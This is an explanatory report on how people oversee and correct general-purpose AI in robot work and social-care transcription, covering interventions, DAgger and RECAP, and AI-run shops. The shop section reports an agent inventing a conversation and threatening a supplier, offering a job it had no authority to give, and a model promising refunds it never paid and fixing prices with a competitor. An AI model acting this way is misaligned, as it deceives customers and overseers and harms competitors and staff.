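# Human oversight and correction of general-purpose AI in physical work and in work with people

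## What does it mean to oversee and correct an AI system at work?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does or produces and has the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome. People now do this daily in workplaces that use general-purpose AI systems. Developers build such a system on a model trained for many tasks, and a company or public body then gives it a particular job, such as packing orders, driving a taxi or drafting records. A welding robot that repeats a programmed path is not general-purpose, because its engineers built it only for that job. A correction is any human input that changes what an AI system does or produces. People can correct a general-purpose system by stopping it, taking over from it, answering its questions, editing its output, repairing its mistakes, giving it new examples, or supplying facts about the place or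 the client.

In February 2026 the San Francisco company Weave Robotics launched Isaac 0, a robot that stands at a table and folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes. When a fold goes wrong, a remote Weave employee looks through the cameras on the robot's head and wrists and moves its arms, usually for five to ten seconds, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*. The employee then hands the job back to the robot (Jungco, 2026, *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*).

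Many social workers in Britain now use AI transcription tools that record a conversation with a client and draft the official note from it. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from the Scottish children's care centre CELCIS, Oliver Bruff described what he and his colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had heard in 39 interviews. One draft attributed suicidal thoughts to a person who had never mentioned any. The social worker caught the passage and removed it before the note reached the council's records. In an interview quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the social worker said the error "could have had implications further on down the road" if it had gone into the records.

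Oversight and correction overlap in both physical work and work with people, but they differ. A supervisor who watches a robot for a whole shift without touching the controls has overseen it without correcting it, while a customer may correct a system they never oversaw by sending back a badly folded shirt. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk. It lists what an overseer needs to be effective: access to the relevant facts, power over the result, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A person who can see the screen but cannot change the result is therefore not overseeing the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes two layers, a task layer where the work happens and an oversight layer around it, connected by monitoring and intervention.

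### Veto, information and teaching

The Weave employee and the social worker both used a veto, meaning they stopped an output or replaced it. Using a veto takes relatively little expertise. Someone who doesn't know how to fold a shirt can still press a stop button when a robot is about to tear one.

The information requirement is more demanding, because the person has to know something that the system doesn't. Much of this is local context, meaning facts, habits, rules and preferences of a particular place or person that were absent from the system's training and that it may have no way to observe. Bruff's interviewees described drafts that contained the wrong people's names, and one that dwelt on the weather or a pet when the important matter was that a child's parents were arguing at home and the child was distressed. The social worker who had been in the room knew which of these details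 belonged in the record. The person who can override a machine does not always have this local knowledge. Weave's remote employees, for example, receive video and diagnostic data but no sound, so they can see a crooked sleeve but cannot hear the owner explain how she likes her sleeves folded.

Teaching gives the system an example or a judgement that changes how it behaves later. In robotics, teaching changes the policy, the learned rule that turns what a robot observes into its next action. Ultra, a company whose robots pack online orders, uses models developed by Physical Intelligence. In a post by Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra says that its staff step in when a robot falters and that their interventions become data for the next version of the model.

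Some kinds of feedback give a robot much more detail than others. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates corrective feedback, which shows how to improve an action, from evaluative feedback, which rates how well the action went. A worker who guides the gripper to the hem of a towel shows the robot a better movement, but if the worker only marks the finished fold as poor, the robot must find a better movement largely by trial and error.

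A single act can do several of these jobs. Taking over the robot's arms overrides its movement, and it also teaches the system if the company records the takeover and trains on it. Deleting a false sentence from a case note repairs only that record. The transcription tool will be just as prone to the error at the next meeting unless its developer collects such edits and uses them. People can therefore keep making the same correction for months, so a large number of corrections doesn't show that a system is learning.

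### Before, during and after the action

Each of these contributions can come before the system acts, while it acts or afterwards, but they do not keep equally well.

A veto is most useful early. Some of the local authorities in the Ada Lovelace interviews ban transcription tools from statutory meetings altogether, which is a veto in advance. During the action, an overseer can veto by stopping the system or taking over. Afterwards, they can only reverse what is reversible and forbid a repetition. Information is also less useful when it comes late. For example, a warning that a client finds recording devices frightening helps most before the meeting starts. Teaching depends less on timing, because a mistake can still serve as an example days later. Developers gather demonstrations before they put a robot to work, record takeovers while it runs, and label its failures from the logs later.

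When an AI tool produces text, the action to oversee is the use of that text. A social worker who edits a draft acts after the tool has written it but before anyone has relied on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, treats this interval as critical in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. It accepts that oversight can also happen before deployment, but regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential.

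Organisations must also choose how much of the work a person examines. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a law scholar at TU Dresden, distinguished several arrangements in a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise. Three of them recur in both physical work and work with people.

Under approval, a person approves each output before it takes effect. For example, Stephen Morgan, service director of Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the CELCIS audience that staff must edit every AI-drafted note and take ownership of it before they copy it into the records system. Approval gives the most control, but the work of checking grows with every output. Some social workers check their drafts in a few minutes while others need hours, according to Parker (2026) in *Scribe and prejudice?*, and nobody has established which of them check properly.

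Supervision means that one person watches many actions and steps in on a few. Weave's robots work under this arrangement. It takes less human time per action because most actions go ahead without anyone's explicit consent, but this also lets unnoticed errors go ahead. To step in, the supervisor must notice the problem or receive an alert while there is still time to act.

In a review, someone goes through all the records or a sample of them after the system has acted, either on a schedule or because an affected person has complained. Review cannot prevent the first harm, but it can expose patterns that are hard to see in any one case. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which a social worker would find harder to spot than a plain falsehood. Someone who compares several hundred summaries is more likely to notice it.

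The usual terms don't clearly distinguish these arrangements. Lauber-Rönsberg uses "human in the loop" for approval and "human on the loop" for monitoring with the power to intervene. Companies use "human in the loop" more loosely. Suppliers of transcription tools use it for the social worker who checks each note, and Ultra uses it for staff who occasionally rescue a packing robot. A buyer who hears the phrase knows that a person is involved, but not whether that person sees every output or one in a thousand. The distinction also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use.

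### Why some outputs are harder to take back

A person can approve an AI system's output only if there is time to review it before it takes effect. A draft on a screen allows this by default, because it does nothing until someone files or sends it. If a reviewer deletes a false sentence before then, the sentence doesn't affect the client.

A moving robot has no such pause. Its policy issues movement commands in quick succession and the motors carry them out at once, so nobody can approve each one. A person can approve the task beforehand or halt the robot partway through. Halting prevents further movement but doesn't undo damage already done, such as a broken glass. Stopping can even be more dangerous than continuing, for instance when a robot arm is holding up something heavy or a vehicle is in a live traffic lane.

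What an AI system says to a client, like a physical movement, is harder to undo than a draft. Suppose a system in a clinic tells a patient not to worry about a test result that is in fact serious. A clinician can retract the statement, but the patient has already heard it and may have gone home, cancelled an appointment or told the family. Even if not, the patient now has two conflicting messages and has to decide which one to trust.

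How soon an output takes effect and how hard it is to reverse are better guides to the oversight it needs than whether the work is physical. A badly folded towel takes a few seconds to refold, but a draft becomes much harder to correct once it enters a file that other people rely on. A social worker in Professional Social Work Magazine described a child's file that had ended up with wrong names, or with a passage about somebody's cat, because a colleague had not proofread properly. If such a file goes to court, its readers may have no reason to suspect the error and no memory of the conversation to check it against.

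### Interventions and how to count them

An intervention is a correction that a person makes while a robot or vehicle is operating, usually by taking control or giving an instruction. A person can intervene from a distance in two ways. In teleoperation, the person directly controls the machine's movements, as when a Weave employee briefly takes over a robot's arms. In remote assistance, the person gives advice or an answer, and the machine keeps control of its own movements. For example, a worker might tell a halted taxi that the traffic cones ahead close only the left lane, and the taxi then steers itself past them. Teleoperation needs a fast and steady connection because delayed video delays the operator's reactions, whereas a stationary taxi can usually wait a few seconds for an answer.

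The intervention rate is how often people intervene, and it can't be interpreted without its unit. Operators may count interventions per hour, per mile or per task, or measure them as a share of operating time. Physical Intelligence publishes Weave's results both as interventions per full load of laundry and as the percentage of total time in which the robot worked autonomously. These two measures can give very different impressions of the same machine. A robot that needs six ten-second corrections in an hour is autonomous for more than 98% of the time, yet somebody has to step in every ten minutes on average. If operators need only five seconds per correction, the percentage rises while the number of interruptions stays the same. Neither figure shows how serious the errors were, because straightening a collar counts the same as preventing an injury.

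### From remote handling to general-purpose models

Remote control of machines is older than machine learning. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) traces teleoperation to the nuclear research of the 1940s, when operators began handling radioactive material from a safe distance. Mechanical linkages carried their movements to the material and the forces back to their hands. The linkages limited the range, and in later decades engineers replaced them with electrical connections, but the human operator still supplied every movement.

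Greater distance between operator and machine brought delay. An operator who sees the result of a movement late tends to move a little, wait for the picture to catch up and move again, which is safe but very slow. *Tactile Robotics* (2025) recounts that William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan addressed this "move-and-wait" problem in 1967 with supervisory control, in which a person directs and watches a partly autonomous machine. The machine handles the details on the spot, including contact with objects, where it can react faster than a human. Weave's laundry service divides the labour in much the same way, with a learned policy doing what the machine's controller did then.

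Correcting a controller of that period did not by itself improve its performance. Researchers in imitation learning, where a robot learns its policy from human examples, found ways for robots to learn from corrections. In the classical algorithm DAgger, the robot acts, the algorithm queries a human expert for the right action, and the answers are added to the training data. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes a later variant, HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to intervene. The teacher watches, takes over when the robot drifts towards an unsafe situation, and steers it back. A safety supervisor already does something close to this, so the same intervention could now protect the work and improve the policy.

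General-purpose models entered this line of work in about 2023. In July of that year, Google DeepMind presented RT-2 as a vision-language-action model (VLA), a model that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. A company that wants a folding or packing robot can now adapt such a model with its own data. Previously, it would have had to build most of the software itself. Ultra, a vendor, argues that VLAs improve with more data and do not need engineers to anticipate every odd parcel. General-purpose models also changed work with people. Bruff attributes the recent gains in transcription accuracy to foundation models like those behind ChatGPT, and those gains are a large part of why public bodies became interested in AI transcription.

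The wider range of tasks has not yet removed the need for a remote operator. Weave's next robot, Isaac 1, moves around the home, clears clutter and makes beds, but New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties* notes that it too may need a remote operator to finish the job.

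## Why do general-purpose systems need local knowledge?

A general-purpose AI system starts work in a new kitchen, clinic or shop with broad training but very little local knowledge. People have to supply what it lacks for four reasons: small errors accumulate over long tasks, some facts never reach the system's sensors or files, skilled workers know a lot that nobody has written down, and different people want different things from the same job. A more capable model helps with some of these problems much more than with others. Since 2025, the San Francisco company Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of small shops and a café, where several of these problems appeared together.

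### How small errors add up

If a job takes 1,000 independent steps and every step has to succeed, a robot that gets 99.9% of its steps right has about a 37% chance of finishing the job (0.999 to the power of 1,000). For a 2,000-step job, the chance is about 14%. To finish the 1,000-step job nine times out of ten, the robot would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

Most mistakes do not ruin the job, although this calculation assumes that they all do. If the robot or a person repairs nine in ten mistakes before they spoil the job, only one step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the success rate rises from 37% to about 90%. A supervisor who catches nine in ten mistakes in time would therefore improve the success rate as much as a robot that made a tenth as many.

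The steps are rarely independent, however, because one mistake tends to make the next more likely. Suppose engineers film a person folding towels and train a policy to copy the movements. The person hardly ever drops a corner, so the recordings contain few examples of how to pick one up. When the policy drops a corner, it faces a scene unlike those in its training, a mismatch between training and use that researchers call distribution shift. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, and a wrong movement takes the towel even further from anything in the recordings.

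In 2010 the roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much errors can compound when a policy learns by imitating a demonstrator. Their bound depends on the number of steps in the task, T, and the chance, ε, that the policy errs at any one step while it is still in situations the demonstrator also visited. In the worst case, the policy gets every step wrong after its first error. A first error at step one then leads to T wrong steps, a first error at step two leads to T − 1, and so on down to one. Each of these has a probability of at most ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or roughly εT²/2. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples the bound. With an error rate of 0.1%, a 100-step task can have about 5 wrong steps on average, and a 200-step task about 20.

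The growth is much slower if people also correct the policy in the states that it reaches by itself, for instance by showing it what to do once the corner has dropped. If the policy then errs with probability ε in the situations it actually meets, the expected number of wrong steps in a task of T steps is εT, which gives 0.1 for the 100-step task and 0.2 for the 200-step task. Ross, Bagnell and their colleague Geoffrey Gordon proved a linear bound of this kind for DAgger, which trains a policy in this way, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They also tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it beat earlier methods on both.

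Their bound includes a multiplier for how much one wrong action worsens the result, assuming that the expert takes over straight afterwards. The multiplier is small if the robot drops a corner of the towel. A mistake that spoils everything that follows, such as tearing the towel, can make the multiplier as large as T, and the bound then grows quadratically again. Learning from corrections therefore helps most with mistakes that somebody can still put right.

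Later theory suggests that the quadratic result does not always hold. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that plain copying can also achieve linear growth if engineers use a suitable training objective and the model can represent how the demonstrator chooses actions. The second condition fails when the demonstrator acts on something the robot cannot perceive. For example, a person may hang up a towel instead of folding it because it feels damp. A robot with only cameras may still be unable to tell which towels were damp after watching a thousand demonstrations.

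### Facts that the system cannot observe

Two closed cartons look identical, but one contains glass. A robot with only a camera has to treat them alike, however capable its model is, because it receives the same input from both. It can handle every carton as if it held glass, which is safe but slow, or it can get more information, perhaps from a barcode or the person who packed the carton. When two situations look the same to a system but call for different actions, the system will get one wrong unless some cautious action suits both.

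Another sensor would be enough to capture some of these facts. With a scale, a robot could detect that a carton is heavier than it looks, and with a microphone, Weave's remote staff could hear the owner of the laundry. Other facts exist only in someone's memory. A care worker may know that a resident has stopped going to the dining room because a friend who used to sit there has died, but a system that searches the notes won't find this if nobody wrote it down.

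A system can also lack access to a fact that is on record. It may not have permission to read the file, or it may have read the file weeks ago and since lost the contents. Language models work within a context window, the amount of text a model can process at one time. When a long job outgrows the window, older material drops out unless the system saves it and retrieves it when it is needed.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

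The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. We can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't explain how. Much manual skill is like this. An experienced nurse can show a student how to find a vein by touch, but a written account would leave out most of what her fingers are doing.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He thought no planning office could collect all knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", because it is scattered among many people and statistics leave out the details that matter. A shipper, for example, uses such knowledge to make a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty.

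Knowledge of passing local circumstances and tacit skill pose different difficulties for an AI system, though people often confuse them. The shipper could easily put his knowledge into a sentence, but he has no reason to publish it, and it will be out of date by next week. A nurse's skill with veins stays much the same for years but can't be put into words. A developer can therefore record many demonstrations of the nurse's skill and train a model on them once, but the system needs new information every time the shipper's knowledge changes.

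The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers did well at things adults find hard, such as board games and intelligence tests, but badly at the perception and movement that a one-year-old manages. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, which now happen without conscious thought, while abstract reasoning is recent and comparatively shallow. If he was right, the skills we find easiest are also the ones we are least able to describe. They are largely missing from the text that language models train on.

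The Chinese company AGIBOT tested six wheeled robots with arms in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours on 2 and 3 November 2026. The robots greeted customers, made coffee, served hot food, restocked shelves and cleaned tables, according to G4Food's *Roboți umanoizi testați 24 de ore într-un magazin din China* (2026). The company counted 1,730 completed tasks. Almost 40% of these were greetings and customer service, according to CHIP's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026), and only 147 were coffees. The total is about 12 tasks per robot per hour, although nobody outside the company knows how long each robot was working.

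Four of the six robots passed AGIBOT's own assessment. The organisers had set traps, such as mixing regular and sugar-free cola and blocking an aisle with a person and a box, and CHIP reports that the robots could tell the products apart and get around the obstacles. The cleaning robot failed when it met a full rubbish bin in its usual path. It left its route, went out of the shop and could not find its way back, G4Food reports. The restocking robot did not reliably notice and fill the gaps left by sold goods. A new human employee would have handled both problems on the first morning without instruction.

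### People want different things

Even a system that knew everything else about a home would still need to know what the people in it want. Suppose half the households in a city fold their towels in half and the rest fold them in thirds. A robot that has learned only what is common in the city will annoy about half of its owners. More data from other households won't help, because the right fold depends on the household.

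Such differences matter more in work with people. One patient wants to hear the survival statistics, while another wants to know only what happens next. Rules also differ between workplaces. One council allows an AI transcription tool in its statutory meetings, and another forbids it.

A system may well predict such preferences from a person's past choices. But people are entitled to change their minds, and sometimes two people with an equal say disagree. If one partner is saving magazines that the other is tired of, a prediction that is right 95% of the time doesn't settle whether a robot may throw the magazines out.

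### What happened when AI models ran shops

Andon Labs' first shop was a refrigerator, a few baskets and an iPad checkout in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For about a month in spring 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

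Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes a shop run by an AI agent, Claudius, that lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When tungsten cubes became a craze in the office, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss.

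Lack of information explains only part of this, because people also gave Claudius local facts and the corrections didn't last. A customer told it that nobody would pay $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, but it kept the price. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a discount when they made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, then began offering them again within days. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service.

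Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports that the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 and gave the agent better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for an item, and a customer database helped it keep track of orders. Revised instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed, but the company counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes.

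Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, which was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic suspects that the two shared many blind spots.

People therefore still had to rescue the business. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius offered another employee a job as a security guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. Staff also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. The technology site Futurism reports that Wall Street Journal reporters set out to manipulate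 a similar pair of agents in their newsroom, and that the business, which began with $1,000, went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

Andon Labs then opened a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the goods and hired the staff. By late April 2026 the shop had lost about $13,000, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle. It had also scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush, which it changed after the team raised the matter. By September about $60,000 of the $100,000 remained, according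 to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays SFGate's account of a visit.

The shop's human clerk also had to decide which of Luna's instructions to follow. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He sometimes ignored requests to check the back room because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Even so, he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

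Luna, the AI agent that manages the shop Andon Market, wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website, that it makes dozens of decisions a day and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Luna can only ask for help this way if it notices that something is wrong. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider the worker's position. Luna recommended dismissal only after this prompt, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

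Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona that at first used Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, found wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed this to the context window, saying that once an old order had dropped out of it, Mona had no record of placing that order.

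Other mistakes came from not knowing the café's kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs account in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff explained this, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

By November, Andon Labs had moved Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, to a newer OpenAI model, but the café was still losing customers. Over the summer, Mona had stopped ordering fresh food because pastries were going to waste, which left a wrapped chocolate ball as the only thing to eat, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). A barista described lunchtime groups who asked for food, walked out and said they would not return. Most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them Mona's computing costs equalled or exceeded the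 takings, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). Mona had figures for the wasted pastries, but the till did not record customers who left without buying anything, so only the barista could see the larger loss.

These shops are weak evidence about profitability, but better evidence about which mistakes occur and who has to notice them. Andon Labs ran only one of each kind, wanted to find failures more than to earn money, and had no human-managed shop on the same street for comparison. New cafés with human managers often lose money too. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that in June 2026 Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted people could do much better than the office vending machine was doing by then.

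Andon Labs also runs a simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The company estimates that a strong human strategy would end the year with about $63,000. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017, more than rival models from Google and OpenAI. Nearly everything that matters in the simulation reaches the model as text, so a missing sensor can't explain the gap. The models seem to have trouble with the length of the job, although the human figure is an estimate, not the result of a person playing the full year.

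Opus 4.6 also earned some of its money by promising refunds it didn't pay and by fixing prices with a competitor. Claudius and Opus 4.6 were both trying to follow an instruction to make a profit, but Claudius was too generous to its customers and Opus 4.6 was too ruthless. Few shop owners would want either, but the instruction did not include how much they care about honesty and goodwill.

### Could better models supply the missing context?

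Many developers think the need for local help is temporary. Much of what looks like local knowledge is common to most places. A model trained on thousands of kitchens can predict where the plates are, and if it is wrong, the owner can correct it once and the system can store the answer. These developers expect people to make fewer corrections every year as models improve, until the remaining ones hardly matter.

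The best evidence for this in robotics comes from Physical Intelligence, whose models Weave and Ultra use. In April 2026 the company's *π0.7* reported a model that performed as well as versions trained for a single task. It could also follow new spoken or written commands, operate unfamiliar kitchen appliances and fold laundry on a robot for which the company had no laundry data. The company ran these tests itself and calls the results the "first signs" that a model can recombine skills. In March 2026 it presented a memory system that keeps recent events as raw observations and older ones as notes in plain language. With this system, a robot can follow a task for up to fifteen minutes and change its approach after a mistake without retraining.

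Stronger models help most with compounding error. For a given success rate, the length of job that a robot can finish is inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can take on jobs ten times as long. A model that repairs its own mistakes can take on even longer jobs. Fifteen minutes is still far from a whole shift, but the figure could grow. People will still be needed to prevent mistakes that nobody can repair afterwards, by approving the action beforehand or stopping it in time.

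When a system cannot observe a fact, a person or an instrument must supply it, even though a better model can make better guesses about the two cartons and may be better at detecting when information is missing and asking someone. Mona's newer model did not bring the pastries back, whereas a customer counter at the door or a weekly report from the barista might have. Facts that a system has received and then lost are an easier problem, because better memory should prevent most duplicate orders. But storing a fact is not enough if nothing prompts the system to look it up, as with Luna's forgotten attendance policy, which was in its memory all along.

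Whether models can learn unwritten knowledge through training depends on how long that knowledge stays valid. Manual skills change little, and models can acquire them from demonstrations and practice even though no one can put them into words. Moravec's paradox already applies somewhat less than it did. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence described how a further-trained version of its model solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks. The rubbish bin in Shanghai suggests that reliable use of such skills in a busy shop is further off, but more training could plausibly fix that sort of failure. Hayek's kind of knowledge, however, keeps changing. A model can't learn from training in spring that the road outside the café will be closed on Thursday, so someone on the spot or a live source of data has to provide that information.

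Preferences will continue to come from people. A model with a good memory does not need to ask twice how someone likes their towels, and more detailed instructions could have required Opus 4.6 to honour its refunds. Memory and detailed instructions could make corrections rare in a household with settled habits, but some would still be needed. The owner may want the towels folded differently next month, and the robot cannot know that until she tells it.

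## How do robots learn from human corrections?

A robot learns from a correction only if somebody records it and retrains the policy on the recording. In the simplest methods, the policy copies whatever the person did. Newer methods also use the robot's own attempts, and they differ mainly in how much they rely on the person's corrections being right.

### One cycle of human-gated DAgger

In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the person who watches the robot decides when to take over. Suppose a company wants a two-armed robot to assemble cardboard boxes. Operators first demonstrate the job by teleoperation, and engineers train a policy to copy them. Each cycle then has four steps:

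1. The policy runs. The robot picks up a flat sheet of cardboard and begins to fold it while an operator watches.
2. The operator takes over. The robot has picked up two sheets that were stuck together, so the operator takes control of the arms, puts one sheet back and lets the robot continue.
3. The computer stores the takeover. For each moment it keeps the camera images, the position of the arms and the movement that the operator chose.
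4. Engineers add the takeover to the demonstrations and retrain the policy on the whole collection.

Because the operator's example starts from a situation that the policy's own actions led to, training on it helps keep small errors from compounding. The retrained policy will make other mistakes, so the engineers repeat the cycle.

HG-DAgger learns only from the moments when a person is in control. Sirius, a system that Huihan Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin presented in 2023, also learns from the robot's own actions. It weights every recorded action in training, giving more weight to human interventions and less to the robot's actions just before a takeover, because those actions probably caused the problem. But Sirius still trains its policy by copying, and a policy that only copies will rarely become faster or more precise than the people it learned from.

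### How RECAP grades the robot's own attempts

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's autonomous attempts (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, π*0.6). A robot that simply copied its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes, so learning from them calls for reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and error by favouring the actions that led to better results.

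Robots learn partly from a person who marks each attempt as a success or a failure. But each label covers several minutes of movement, and the cause of a failure may come well before the failure is visible. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that grasps the portafilter at the wrong angle will struggle to insert it later.

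To find such mistakes, RECAP trains a second model, called a value function, which uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how well an attempt is going. The robot loses one point for every time step and takes a large penalty at the end if it fails. If an attempt is heading for success, its value is therefore minus the number of steps left. A situation that usually ends in failure has a very low value. The value function learns these estimates from recorded attempts with known outcomes.

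RECAP then calculates the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse things went than the value function expected:

advantage = reward over the next N steps + value after those steps − value now

When engineers train the robot for a particular task, they set N to 50. The robot receives 50 movement commands a second, so this is about one second of work.

An action gets the label "positive" if its advantage is above a chosen threshold, and "negative" otherwise. The policy receives this label as text alongside its instruction. It trains on all the data, including the failures, and learns what people and robots did in each situation when things went well and when they went badly. When the robot goes to work, engineers always give the policy the positive label to ask for the kind of movement that went well. The robot no longer needs the value function at that point, so RECAP doesn't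 slow it down.

The labels improve the policy through Bayes' rule. Suppose that in a given situation the robot made a quick fold in 30% of past attempts and a slow fold in 70%. Quick folds received a positive label 80% of the time and slow folds 20%. Among the positive examples, the share of quick folds is 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. A policy that has learned the labels correctly will choose the quick fold about 63% of the time when given the positive label, up from 30%.

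After each round of attempts, the engineers retrain the value function, recalculate the labels and retrain the policy. They start both models from their original pre-trained versions each time so that the models don't drift over several rounds. According to the 2026 conference version of Amin, Aniceto and colleagues' *π*0.6*, a round of policy training took about 200 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip on average, ranging from 20 to 520 hours depending on the task.

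### A worked example

Suppose a robot is folding a T-shirt and the value function predicts that it will need another 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. The value now is −1,000. The robot loses 50 points over the next 50 steps whatever it does, so the advantage depends on the value at the end of them.

| What the robot does in the next 50 steps | Value afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the expected progress | −950 | −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0 |
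| Makes a quick, neat fold | −900 | −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50 |
| Crumples the shirt | −1,200 | −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250 |

With a threshold of +20, only the neat fold gets a positive label, and ordinary progress gets a negative one, because the aim is to improve on the robot's usual performance. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they labeled only about 10% positive so that the policy would learn from its fastest movements.

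Suppose an operator takes over and spends the first second working out how to hold the shirt. The shirt is no closer to being folded, so the value is still −1,000 and the advantage is −50. The usual rule would give this second a negative label, but RECAP gives every human correction a positive label without using the value function. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. In the conference version, they acknowledge that people can't guarantee the best action and that a takeover can disrupt the work. They therefore rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself, and leave speed and finer technique to practice.

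### What the robots learned to do

Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on a stationary robot with two arms, simple grippers and three cameras. The company's staff judged every attempt against the task's criteria, such as whether the shirt was on the stack or the coffee had spilled.

| Task | Time limit | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
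| Fold 11 types of laundry | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

The most informative comparison is with the same model adapted to each task using demonstrations alone. Relative to that baseline, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful attempts per hour) on the espresso and varied laundry tasks and cut their failure rates by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, for which the researchers measured only one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt.

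On T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. The robot was already succeeding more than 90% of the time after the first round, so most of the improvement in the second came from speed. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. By the end, the robot folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit, and most of its failures came from running out of time.

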